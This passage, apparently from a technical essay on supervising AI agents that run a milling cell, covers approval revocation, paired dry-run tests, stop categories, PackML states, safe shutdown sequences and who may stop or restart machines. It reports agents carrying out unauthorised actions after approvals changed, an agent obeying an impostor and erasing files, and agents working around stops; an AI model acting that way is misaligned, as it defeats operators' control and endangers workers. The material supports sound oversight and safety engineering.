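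Agno stored the earlier approval as a pending item and executed it before passing the new text to the model, so the model could not have followed that text in time. The new transfer also failed in two of the 16 runs with GPT-6.1-Sol and eight with DeepSeek. In a third type of change, the agent handed its remaining approved work to a specialist agent. This left work undone in seven runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, one with DeepSeek and none with GPT-6.1-Sol. The set-up differed between models, so the differences in their results mean little.

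For the bracket cell, this means that typing "don't cut 83, cut 84 instead" into a chat window may not cancel the cut on 83. The engineer needs a control that cancels the pending approval itself, and the software has to process it before resuming anything. (Changing the scope of the whole job needs a fuller procedure.)

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the same weakness in LangChain and tests a repair. While an agent waited for approval, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts or permissions behind its request. When the agent resumed, LangChain's normal approval step carried out all 28 affected writes. With an added check immediately before each action, the software refused all 28. The check and the scoring applied the same rule, so a perfect result was almost guaranteed. In a related set of tasks, however, such a check blocked none of the writes that were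 still valid.

Telling the model that an approval or a supporting fact has changed helps if the message arrives in time. In 36 runs per model with such a change midway, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 unauthorised actions without a notice and one with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 without a notice and none with it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much older model, still completed 15 with the notice, mostly because it issued the final command together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it. A notice is therefore a useful addition to the check just before the action, but it can't replace that check.

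Cancelling a task doesn't prove that its work has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the controller confirms a cancellation, revokes the agent's credentials and detects that its program has exited, but a message already in a queue still takes effect. In the paper's small test suite, work that was already scheduled got through when the software only cancelled the task or only revoked the authority behind it. It was blocked when the receiving system also rejected commands under the old authority. The paper's design reports work as ended, not ended or unknown, and never counts a timeout as success. An operator's screen could similarly show "withdrawal sent" until the PLC confirms that it holds no command under the old approval.

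Software also needs separate checks for withdrawn permission and revised tasks. According to *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), software that checks only for withdrawn permission can pass every cancellation test and still fail every test in which the task changes while a command is waiting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that what a withdrawal can prevent depends on how far the operation has gone. Once the cutter is in the metal, acting on a withdrawal means stopping the machine safely.

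### A paired test for a plant

Deng and colleagues worked with retail, banking and office tasks, and picked many of them because they looked likely to fail, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a factory would see these faults. They could also copy a shop's database and run both decisions from an identical state, which a factory can't do with a half-cut bracket. The mechanisms may well apply to factories, though, because a machining cell could use the same toolkits to pass approvals to its agent.

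A plant can adapt their method with a dry run, in which the machine moves without a blank or a tool. The outline below is for the bracket cell. The usual guards and interlocks stay active throughout.

1. Put the cell in a recorded starting position, with a dummy bracket 82 ready to unload and the program for blank 83 ready to run. Clear any old requests.
2. Have the agent request both actions, and save the requests so that every run uses the same ones.
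3. Decide what will count as evidence. For the cut, that could be movement recorded by the axis position sensor. For the unloading, it could be a sensor in the tray.
4. Approve both. Within a set time, say five minutes, the robot must unload the dummy and the axis must follow the program for 83.
5. Restore the starting position, approve the unloading and reject the cut. The robot must still unload the dummy, and the axis must not start the cut at any point in the five minutes.

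The approval run has to come first because it shows that the machine makes the cut when approved. If a loose cable keeps the axis still in both runs, the rejection will appear to have stopped the cut. Deng and colleagues similarly excluded two workflows that did not carry out the protected action even after an approval.

The evidence must come from sensors, because a success message can be false, as the simulated conveyor's was. The sensor log should cover the whole five minutes, because a movement that starts and then reverses still violates the refusal.

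Once the basic pair works, the plant can repeat it under the conditions that caused the failures above:

- restart the agent software between the request and the answer
- approve both actions in one combined reply, then in separate replies
- leave the request unanswered until it expires, then press Approve
- approve the cut, then withdraw the approval before the axis moves
- approve the cut, then lower the simulated clamp pressure below its limit
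- approve the cut on 83, then replace it with a cut on 84 in the message that resumes the agent

Joshi adds a test case in which someone stops the agent while a request is open and then presses Allow. The late approval must have no effect, and the software should tell the model that nobody refused the request and that it lapsed because of the stop. He suggests running such timing-dependent cases thirty times, because a fault that depends on milliseconds may not appear on the first run. A simulated clock lets testers check a 24-hour limit in seconds.

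If a test never fails in *n* independent runs, the plant can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. Repeating one easy case gives weaker evidence than this, so the plant should spread its runs across different actions and interruptions.

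When a run fails, the logs should show where the decision stopped taking effect. If the agent never issued the approved command, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. If the agent issued the command but it went no further, the agent software is the likely cause. If the axis moved after a rejection, the engineer should check whether the workflow reads the human's answer and whether an older approval was still waiting in a queue. An update to any of these parts can bring a fault back, so the plant should rerun the paired tests before the updated cell cuts metal again.

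## Pausing, stopping and aborting a machine

Once a cut has begun, a person can stop the moving machine in four ways. A hold pauses the job, and an abort ends it for good. An emergency stop, triggered by a single action, overrides everything else to avert harm. A normal stop brings the machine to rest in an orderly way, perhaps for maintenance, and the agent may still have permission to finish the brackets afterwards.

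Holds and aborts apply to the task, while normal and emergency stops apply to the machine. If the operator stops the machine but nobody ends the task, the agent may treat the stop as a fault and look for a way around it. Looking for a workaround is useful when a conveyor fails, but not when a person has stopped the machine on purpose.

### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power that drives the motion. The table is based on Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*.

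| Category | What the controller does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | No drive power |
| 1 | Brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power | No drive power |
| 2 | Brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on | At rest, with the drives live |

Engineers call category 0 an uncontrolled stop because the drives no longer control the motion. In this stop, each joint of a robot brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossaries* of one robot manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. The *Product manual* for the IRC5, a robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about a second.

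Cutting the power immediately doesn't always stop a machine fastest. A heavy spindle without power or a brake can coast for some time, and Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to keep people out of the area until the machine has stopped. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is not. A hold will often be a category 2 stop because the cell has to be able to resume.

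### The emergency stop and its reset

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for emergency stops. An emergency stop must be able to override the machine at all times and in every operating mode. The person pressing the button should not have to think about the consequences, so the designer must ensure beforehand that the machine stops without creating new hazards.

An emergency stop overrides other machine functions, but it must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression or the means of freeing a trapped person. ISO notes that some equipment, such as brakes and magnetic chucks, may therefore have to keep running. A magnetic chuck holds the workpiece in place, and if it releases it while the cutter is still turning, the cutter can throw the workpiece across the cell.

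An emergency stop stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it by hand, and until then no start command may work on the equipment it stopped. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that the reset has to happen at the device that triggered the stop, so nobody can reset it remotely from a control room.

The reset also must not start the machine. IEC 60204-1, quoted in ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, states that a reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". Suppose a technician has climbed into the cell to free a jam, and a colleague who can't see him releases the button. If that restarted the robot, it would move before anyone had checked that the cell was empty, whereas a separate start command gives someone the chance to check.

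An agent's software may also hold a command that arrived during the stop and deliver it as soon as the machine reports ready. The machine would then move just after the reset, even though the reset itself did not start any motion. The stop should therefore cancel waiting commands as well as block them, as in the experiments by D'Agati and colleagues.

ISO also states that an emergency stop does not replace guards, and that nobody should rely on it to prevent an unexpected start. The technician in the cell needs to isolate the machine from its power supply before reaching in.

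### Holding, stopping, aborting and clearing in PackML

Machines from different makers would be easier to supervise if they all used the same commands. PackML (Packaging Machine Language) provides a common set. It began in packaging and now covers many kinds of production line. Its developers based it on ISA-88, a standard for batch production, and made the terms of the two consistent in 2008, according to Control Engineering's *ISA88 Part 5 workgroup reviews PackML status, ISA88 TR02 document*. The OPC Foundation publishes a version for OPC UA, the communication standard that the simulated factory used.

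A machine that is making parts is in the state called Execute. Four commands interrupt it.

| Command | State while the machine complies | State once it has complied | What it takes to produce again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Holding | Held | Unhold, or the end of the condition that caused the hold |
| Suspend | Suspending | Suspended | Usually nothing, once conditions outside the machine return to normal |
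| Stop | Stopping | Stopped | Reset, then Start |
| Abort | Aborting | Aborted | Clear, then Reset, then Start |

The states in the second column matter because stopping takes time. A screen that shows "Held" as soon as the operator presses the button is wrong until the machine has finished Holding.

A held machine may still move. OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* forbids it to make product but lets it "dry-cycle", or run through its motions empty. It may also start producing again by itself, since a hold can end when its internal cause, such as a material shortage, clears. A suspension, which has a cause outside the machine such as a blockage further down the line, normally ends without an operator. Neither behaviour is acceptable when the engineer has paused the job because they doubt the agent. The software should then keep the machine held until a person sends Unhold.

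A machine can enter the Aborting state at any time, on command or because of a fault, and comes to a rapid safe stop. According to the OPC Foundation, it leaves the Aborted state only on an explicit Clear command, after someone has stepped in to correct the fault. It then goes through Clearing to Stopped, where it is stationary but still has power. Reset takes it through Resetting to Idle, and Start takes it through Starting to Execute.

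An emergency stop works independently of this software. The safety system trips the machine directly and also signals PackML to enter its Aborting state, so the recorded state matches what has happened.

PackML's Abort applies to the machine, and aborting the bracket job is a separate action that ends the task. If the blanks are the wrong alloy but the machine is working properly, an ordinary Stop is enough, provided someone also cancels the job. An engineer can clear, reset and start an aborted machine for other work, but this should not restore the agent's permission to make brackets.

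### When the stop itself does damage

Even an escalator has a gentle stop and an abrupt one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how people halt machines and AI systems, describes a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually so that riders don't fall. The emergency stop acts at once, and pressing it needlessly can injure people.

In the bracket cell, the order of events during a stop matters most while the cutter is in the metal. Suppose the end mill is halfway along a slot in blank 83. If the spindle stops before the feed does, the machine pushes a stationary cutter into the aluminium and probably breaks it. If the clamp opens when the power goes off, the blank can fly out. If everything stops together, the cutter stays in the slot, and somebody has to back it out before the spindle can safely turn again.

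A better routine stops the feed, withdraws the cutter along the path it has already cut, and then stops the spindle, keeping the clamp closed throughout. This may take a few seconds. The "feed hold" button on many CNC machines stops only the feed and leaves the spindle turning, so the machine is paused but not in a safe state. In an emergency, the operator should press the red button even if the cutter breaks, but the clamp must still grip.

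Chemical processes are harder to stop safely because the reactions continue after the motors stop. A reactor may hold hot, pressurized material in the middle of a reaction that gives off heat. Cutting power to the whole plant would stop the feed, but it would also stop the cooling pump and the stirrer. The temperature and pressure could then rise until the vessel vented or burst. A safe stop therefore shuts off the feed but keeps the cooling running.

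Process plants therefore have an automatic shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves, which brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Designers commonly make a loss of power or signal drive the process towards that state too. For example, a feed valve might spring shut while a cooling valve springs open. An agent should not be able to alter this system. Perez gives the example of Triton, malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

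### A plant that takes hours to shut down

CSB (2022), the US Chemical Safety Board's report on an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, sets out a full shutdown sequence for a catalytic cracker. This unit uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. The powder circulates between a reactor full of oil vapour and a regenerator full of air, where carbon deposits burn off it. Vapour from the reactor flows to the main column, a tall vessel that separates the products. If the air meets the vapour, the mixture can explode.

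The company that licensed the technology describes nine steps, shortened here:

1. Divert the oil away from the reactor and send in more steam.
2. Lower the pressure in the regenerator to about 2 psi (0.14 bar) below that in the reactor, so that the steam-filled reactor keeps air and oil vapour apart.
3. Feed a little gas, such as natural gas, into the main column to maintain its pressure.
4. Shut down the gas compressors as the reaction dies away.
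5. Circulate the catalyst until it is clean, then close the valve through which it returns to the reactor.
6. Move the remaining catalyst to the regenerator and close the second valve. Empty out as much catalyst as possible while air cools the regenerator from about 680 °C to 150 °C over several hours.
7. Meanwhile, pump the liquid oil out of the column and flush out the rest with steam.
8. Insert a metal plate between the reactor and the column.
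9. Finish the cleaning, isolate the equipment from its energy sources and open it.

The second step was backwards in the refinery's own procedure, which required operators to keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor. They did so for most of the morning of 26 April 2018. They also closed the valve between the two vessels, but five years of wear had left a gap in it. Air passed through the reactor into equipment that still held oil vapour, where two vessels exploded a little over four hours after the operators had cut the feed. The operators were then on steps 6 and 7, about two hours away from inserting the plate. Thirty-six people were injured, and the property damage was about $550 million.

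An agent that followed the refinery's procedure perfectly would have made the same mistake, and a supervisor checking its actions against the procedure would have found nothing wrong. The stopping sequence needs a technical review at least as thorough as the production plan's. It may need a more thorough one because people use the sequence so rarely; the operator at the controls in Superior was shutting the unit down for the first time.

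A hold can be just as dangerous. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Investigation Report* describes an earlier explosion at a similar unit in California while it was in a standby mode called Safe Park. A vibrating turbine had automatically triggered the switch to this mode on 16 February 2015. The control system closed both catalyst valves, stopped the oil feed, shut down the turbine and air blower, and sent steam into the reactor. But oil vapour remained in the main column, and a dust filter that produces sparks stayed on.

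One of the valves had worn and leaked. Two days later, steam was escaping where workers needed to open the turbine, so the operators reduced the flow. The remaining steam could no longer hold back the vapour, which leaked through the worn valve, reached the filter and exploded. The CSB found that ExxonMobil had never set safe operating limits for Safe Park or decided which conditions required a full shutdown.

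In its summary of the Superior accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that standby, startup and shutdown may each need different limits from normal running. This matters for any process that is held while an agent waits for approval, because the approver may be asleep. Someone has to decide in advance which readings to watch during the hold and how long it may last before the plant moves to a full shutdown. The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but, as Perez points out, it rarely specifies what counts as one.

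### When permission ends and nothing is wrong

All these procedures are for cases where something has gone wrong or the work is due to end, but an engineer may also withdraw permission from a machine that is working perfectly. In *Physical AI Safety*, published in the trade magazine *Automation World*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that withdrawn authority is different from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. He wants plants to approve an exit plan for when authority is withdrawn. He writes that PackML, ISA-88, the fail positions of valves and existing safety functions may already provide suitable exits, but that the plant should check what they cover.

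PackML illustrates the gap. A machine usually holds because of conditions inside it and suspends because of conditions elsewhere on the line. A customer cancelling the brackets fits neither case. An emergency stop would be excessive, since nobody is in danger and it might ruin a cutter. Letting the agent finish the batch would be safe, but it would use up blanks that the engineer wants for another order.

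An exit also involves movement. If withdrawing approval cancelled every permission at once, the machine would not even be allowed to pull the cutter out of the metal. The engineer therefore has to approve the exit movements along with the job, and that permission has to outlast the others. An invented plan for the bracket cell might look like this.

| When permission ends | Approved exit | No longer allowed |
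|---|---|---|
| The robot is carrying a blank to the machine | Return it to the rack and park the arm | Loading it |
| The blank is in the clamp, untouched | Keep it clamped and hold | Starting the cut |
| The cutter is in the metal | Stop the feed, withdraw the cutter, stop the spindle, keep the clamp closed | Finishing the cut |
| The robot is holding a finished bracket | Put it in a separate tray | Adding it to the delivery |

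Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing such a plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and checking the machine's response against the approved exit. Random timing is useful because engineers tend to test the moments they have already thought about, but it can miss short phases. If the robot takes three seconds of a six-minute cycle to pass the blank into the clamp, a random moment falls in that phase once in 120 tries on average. The plant would need about 360 tries for a 95% chance of testing that phase at least once. The plant would do better to pick random moments within each phase, starting with dry runs.

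He also wants plants to document who approved the exit, what authority existed throughout the action, and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator (the motor or other device that produces the movement).

### What a delay costs in metres

The last of those figures determines how far a machine travels after someone tries to stop it. The stopping distance *d* is the distance covered before braking begins plus the braking distance:

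*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. Take a robot arm that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² (illustrative figures, like the delays below). Braking alone takes half a second and 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 m.

A hard-wired button with a delay of 20 milliseconds adds 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 m to the arm's travel, for a total of 0.405 m. A button on a screen, whose signal takes 400 milliseconds to pass through several programs and a network, adds 0.6 m, which is most of the resulting total of 0.975 m.

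A plant that has to rely on a slow signal can compensate for the longer stopping distance by limiting the robot's speed. At 0.75 m/s, the arm stops within 0.394 m even with the 400-millisecond delay, which is slightly shorter than its stopping distance at full speed with the hard-wired button.

The calculation doesn't include human reaction time. If someone takes a second to notice the danger and press a button, the arm travels another 1.5 m at full speed, whichever button they press, so a guard or an interlock has to protect anyone within reach. Typing a stop into a chat with the agent is even slower. If the message waits two seconds for the model's next turn, the arm can travel another 3 m, and it will probably have finished its movement by then.

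### The button on the screen

A screen button is good enough for a hold, a normal stop or an abort when nobody is in danger and a second's delay does no harm. It can also cancel queued jobs, end the task and record the reason, which the red emergency stop button can't do.

An on-screen button can't replace the emergency stop. An operator may have to unlock the screen and find the right page instead of stopping the machine with a single action, and the button won't work if the program freezes or the connection drops. An emergency stop can be wireless, since ISO 13850 has provisions for portable controls without cables, but the whole path from the button to the power supply must meet the requirements for a safety function. An ordinary tablet running the agent's software doesn't meet them. The on-screen button should be labelled "Hold job" or "End job" so that nobody goes to it in an emergency.

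A "Stop agent" button may not stop the machine. Perez observes that a halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. In the bracket cell, the milling machine may have the whole program for blank 83 in its memory, and the supervisory software may have five more jobs waiting. If someone shuts down only the agent, the machine finishes its cut, and the cell could keep making brackets for another half an hour.

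When there is no immediate danger, the following order would avoid this:

1. Block new commands from the agent at the server that passes them to the machines.
2. Bring each machine to rest by its approved exit.
3. Delete the queued jobs and cancel every pending approval.
4. Check with the controllers and sensors that nothing is moving or waiting to run.
5. Shut down the agent, and keep its log.

The block comes first because an agent that is still connected may try to work around a stopped machine. The block also doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. As Perez explains, a model's output has an effect only when another program carries it out, so removing that program's access works whatever the model produces.

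If someone is in danger, pressing the red emergency stop button comes before everything else on the list. The person who pressed it, or whoever is responsible for the cell, still has to clear the queues before anyone resets the button.

For a chemical reactor, even the first step, blocking the agent's commands, needs preparation. If the agent has been adjusting the cooling setpoint every few minutes, blocking it leaves the last value in place while the reaction changes. A conventional controller has to take over the cooling as soon as the agent is blocked, and the plant should test that handover before giving anyone a button to stop the agent.

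## Who may approve, stop and restart

A plant that installs a stop button for an AI agent must decide who may press it and who may restart the work, and these need not be the same people. At California's small marine fuel docks, for example, each person conducting an oil transfer must stop it when oil spills into the water. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Oil Discharge Cleanup; Small Marine Fueling Facility Operations*, nobody may resume until the source is secure, the oil is gone and both persons in charge agree, unless the US Coast Guard permits otherwise.

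A similar division would suit a machine run by an AI agent. Many people could stop it, few could restart it, and even fewer could widen its task. The argument for this relies on claims about costs and knowledge, each of which has exceptions.

### The case for unequal powers

Stopping a machine for no reason usually costs less than failing to stop it when something is wrong. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop, *H* the net harm that a timely stop prevents, and *p* the chance that the danger is real. On average, stopping is the better choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

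*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a needless stop of the bracket cell wastes €100 of machine time, and a collision between the cutter and the clamp costs €9,900 (invented figures). An operator who suspects a collision is coming should then stop the cell if the chance of being right is above 1%. Nobody could persuade a manager to stop the cell on a suspicion that weak, which is a good reason to let people stop it without asking.

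Needless stops do cause delays. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways fine people for misuse but leave the alarm within everyone's reach. Pranks are less of a risk in a workshop, where the people on the floor are known, but a stop command sent over a network could come from anyone. Perez describes an agent that took orders from an impostor who had only copied the owner's display name. The agent erased its files, handed over its administrator rights and shut down. Anyone standing at the machine should be able to stop it, but a remote stop should require a login.

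The threshold is higher when the stop itself does damage. If halting the bracket cell mid-cut ruined a cutter and a part, a needless stop would cost €1,100 and the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.

Perez recounts a far worse case from Quebec in July 2013. An engineer had parked a train of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic with too few hand brakes set, so the air brakes were helping to hold it. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The firefighters were entitled to shut down the engine, but they probably didn't know that the air brakes depended on it.

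Engineers can reduce this danger by making the ordinary stop safe for anyone to use, as the approved exits in the bracket cell are meant to do. Where they can't, the person who notices a problem may have to report it to someone who knows the process. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. If someone uses the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop.

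Whoever restarts a machine needs to know what went wrong, whether someone has fixed it, and whether anyone is in the machine's way. The person who stopped it may not know these things. A restart can also reasonably require stronger evidence than a stop. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, and each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly.

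The drawback is delay when the person entitled to restart work is away. Suppose the bracket cell stops at 22:00 on Thursday with six hours of cutting left, and the engineer is asleep until 07:00. If work resumes then, the job will finish at 13:00 on Friday, three hours before its deadline, so it can wait. A job with less slack needs a named deputy on the night shift. Silence should not count as permission to restart in either case. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898, when crews warned following trains with small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off and then saw no signal had to treat that as a sign of danger.

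Slow restarts also make people reluctant to stop a cell. An operator who knows that pressing the stop button will idle the cell until morning will probably wait for much better evidence than a 1% suspicion. If a plant restricts restarts too tightly, operators may therefore not stop the cell in some cases where the plant would want them to. Allowing quick restarts after stops with trivial causes, such as an empty rack, would help to prevent this.

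Widening the task has longer-lasting effects than a restart. If someone raises the permitted feed from 2,000 to 2,500 mm a minute, every later cut may run faster, including those at night. The engineers may have chosen the guard, clamp and cutter for the old limit, and the few people who know all their reasons may also have a delivery date to meet. Someone without that pressure, such as a safety engineer, should have to agree to any change that could endanger people. Narrowing the task is much less risky, and an operator could reasonably do it alone.

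### Recommending a shutdown and ordering one

Chemical plants restrict even who may shut them down, because a mishandled shutdown can cause an explosion. Perez explains that US federal rules on process safety assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). A refusal protects the worker but doesn't stop the plant. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant either, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

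A wider right to stop work may change little if people are afraid to use it. In August 2012, a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention (CSB, 2015). Chevron's workers already had the authority, on paper, to stop an operation they thought unsafe. Surveys showed that they were reluctant to use it, according to *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* (East Bay Express).

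California later wrote a safety rule for its refineries, in force since October 2017. The text, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires employers to guarantee these powers:

- All employees may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- All employees may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard.
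- The qualified operator in charge may carry out such a shutdown.

"All employees" includes contractors' employees. The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown, so a manager can't ignore a warning without a record of it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries Initial Statement of Reasons* (2016) justifies the rule partly on the ground that employees are often the first to become aware of a hazard. The state was also responding to a call for better protection of workers against retaliation. The operator's own power to shut down is just as important, because an operator who holds it by law shouldn't have to persuade a manager that a shutdown is worth the lost production.

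The Chemical Safety Board had asked for a broader stop-work power than California adopted. According to its *Status Change Summary State of California (Chevron R21)*, it wanted workers and their representatives to be able to stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. California's narrower version makes sense for a unit that takes hours to shut down safely. However, it relies heavily on one operator's judgement, and the stop-work clauses set no deadline for answering a recommendation, although an employer has 30 days to answer a written hazard report. Amendments in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) would change other parts of the rule but leave these powers unchanged.

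People who can only recommend a stop need to know that someone has received their message. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez points out that the alarm had worked as designed. If a cleaner in the workshop reports a strange noise from the bracket cell, the operator should reply to the cleaner as well as log the report.

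### The cord, the padlock and the key

Factories divided these powers long before they had AI agents. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a defect or falls behind pulls a cord or, in some plants, presses a button. This calls a team leader, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the work station. If the leader solves the problem before then, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise the line stops there, when the neighbouring workers have finished their own tasks.

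The cord lets any worker call for a stop with little disruption, because most problems never halt the line. It suits defects and delays, which can wait until the car reaches the end of the station. The line also needs emergency stops that work immediately when a person is in danger.

During maintenance, the person in danger controls the restart. Under the US lockout standard, a technician working inside a machine first isolates it from its energy sources and fits a personal padlock, which software cannot open, to the isolating switch. If three people are working inside, each of them fits a lock. Normally, only the person who fitted a lock may remove it, so even the most junior technician can keep the machine off against the plant manager's wishes.

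The standard also covers a technician who goes home and forgets to remove their lock. The employer may remove it only under a set procedure, which includes checking that the technician isn't on site, making all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensuring that they know about the removal before they return to work. A plant could use a similar procedure when the agent needs permission from an absent engineer, and check the facts before anyone acts in the engineer's place.

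Many machine tools and industrial robots have a keyed switch that selects the operating mode. In automatic mode, the guards have to be closed. In manual setup mode, a trained person may work near a robot with the guard open, but the robot moves at no more than 250 mm a second and only while that person holds an enabling switch. The plant limits who may change the safeguards by limiting who carries the key, but this doesn't work if people leave the key in the switch.

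Holding the mode key is like having the power to re-scope, because the key changes what the machine may do and which protections apply. The agent in the bracket cell should have no way to change the mode. If the cell uses passwords instead of keys, the agent's software must not have a password.

### A button that nobody pressed

Perez divides the power to stop something into four dimensions. Technical affordances are the kinds of stop that are physically possible and the harm they may do. Interruption authority is the right to use them. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop, and epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts.

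On 27 February 2026, shortly before five in the morning, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes later. The escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21, although anyone may press an escalator's stop button, stopping it is generally safe, and recognising the danger takes no training. McCluskey died ten days later.

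Two people briefly pulled at the man on the escalator, but no passer-by pressed the stop button in more than twenty minutes. Anyone was allowed to stop the escalator, but nobody was responsible for doing it. Professionals with a clear duty can also fail to act. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

Publicizing stop buttons may encourage people to use them. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach. After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use them. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped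 it within about two minutes. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rescuer was directly ahead of the rider, who had a hand injury. Because a potential rescuer was so close, this one case can't show that the campaign made the difference.

A person on duty can be quicker still. At a Washington station in May 2026, a person with a pushcart fell on an escalator, and the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). For the bracket cell, this suggests keeping the button available to everyone and making one named person on each shift responsible for responding. New staff should also press the button once in practice, so that they don't first use it in an emergency.

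### Alarms with a familiar explanation

On 15 November 2014, a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. CSB (2019) found "a long chain of failures" behind it. High-pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. Perez recounts that staff blamed a common problem, a buildup of condensate, mostly water, in the vent pipes. Two workers then opened valves to deal with what they believed was a routine pressure problem, according to ISHN's *CSB uncovers flaws at DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas*. Liquid methyl mercaptan drained out and killed them.

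The case for letting many people stop a machine depends on those nearby recognising a hazard. At La Porte, experience with the plant led people to blame condensate, which was the wrong explanation. Giving more people the right to stop would probably have achieved little if they had all believed it.

A written trigger might have worked better because it doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis. Suppose the load on the bracket cell's spindle rises, and everyone blames a sensor that gave a false reading last month. The trigger could require the operator to hold the job unless a separate measurement confirms the cause within two minutes. In a chemical plant, the required response would have to be a shutdown or standby mode that engineers had already shown to be safe.

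Such a rule needs alarms that are rare enough to investigate. Before a fatal fire at a BP refinery in September 2022, more than 3,700 alarms sounded in 12 hours, about five a minute. The alarms overwhelmed the operators, and the refinery didn't shut down in time, "through the use of stop work authority or otherwise", according to Chemical Safety Board findings reported in Insurance Journal (2024).

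### What was missing when AI systems did harm

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, used the same written instructions to code every case independently for what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

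He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213, 972 (80%) involved no stop at all.

| Cases with no stop | Number |
|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make or compel it | 506 |
| The technology for a stop was missing | 126 |

Cases of physical harm showed a different pattern. In 64 of these cases, a stop was possible but absent. The technology to stop the system was missing in 51 of them and the authority to do so in 13. Technology was also the more common gap for systems that acted with little supervision, missing in 30 of 35 cases.

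"Missing technology" can mean that a system couldn't detect the danger, even if it had the means to stop. In one of Perez's examples, a Tesla drove under a white lorry in 2016 without braking because its cameras didn't distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

These figures have several weaknesses. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible. The database collects things that went wrong, so a quiet, successful stop is unlikely to appear in it. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how often people fail to stop AI in general. Perez had not chosen the breakdown by type of harm in advance. Of the 51 physical cases with missing technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or medical advice, and only nine involved robots.

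Nine robots are too small a sample to guide factory design. Still, it makes sense to check that a plant's stops work and that its sensors can detect the likely dangers before deciding who may use the stops.

### A proposed division for the bracket cell

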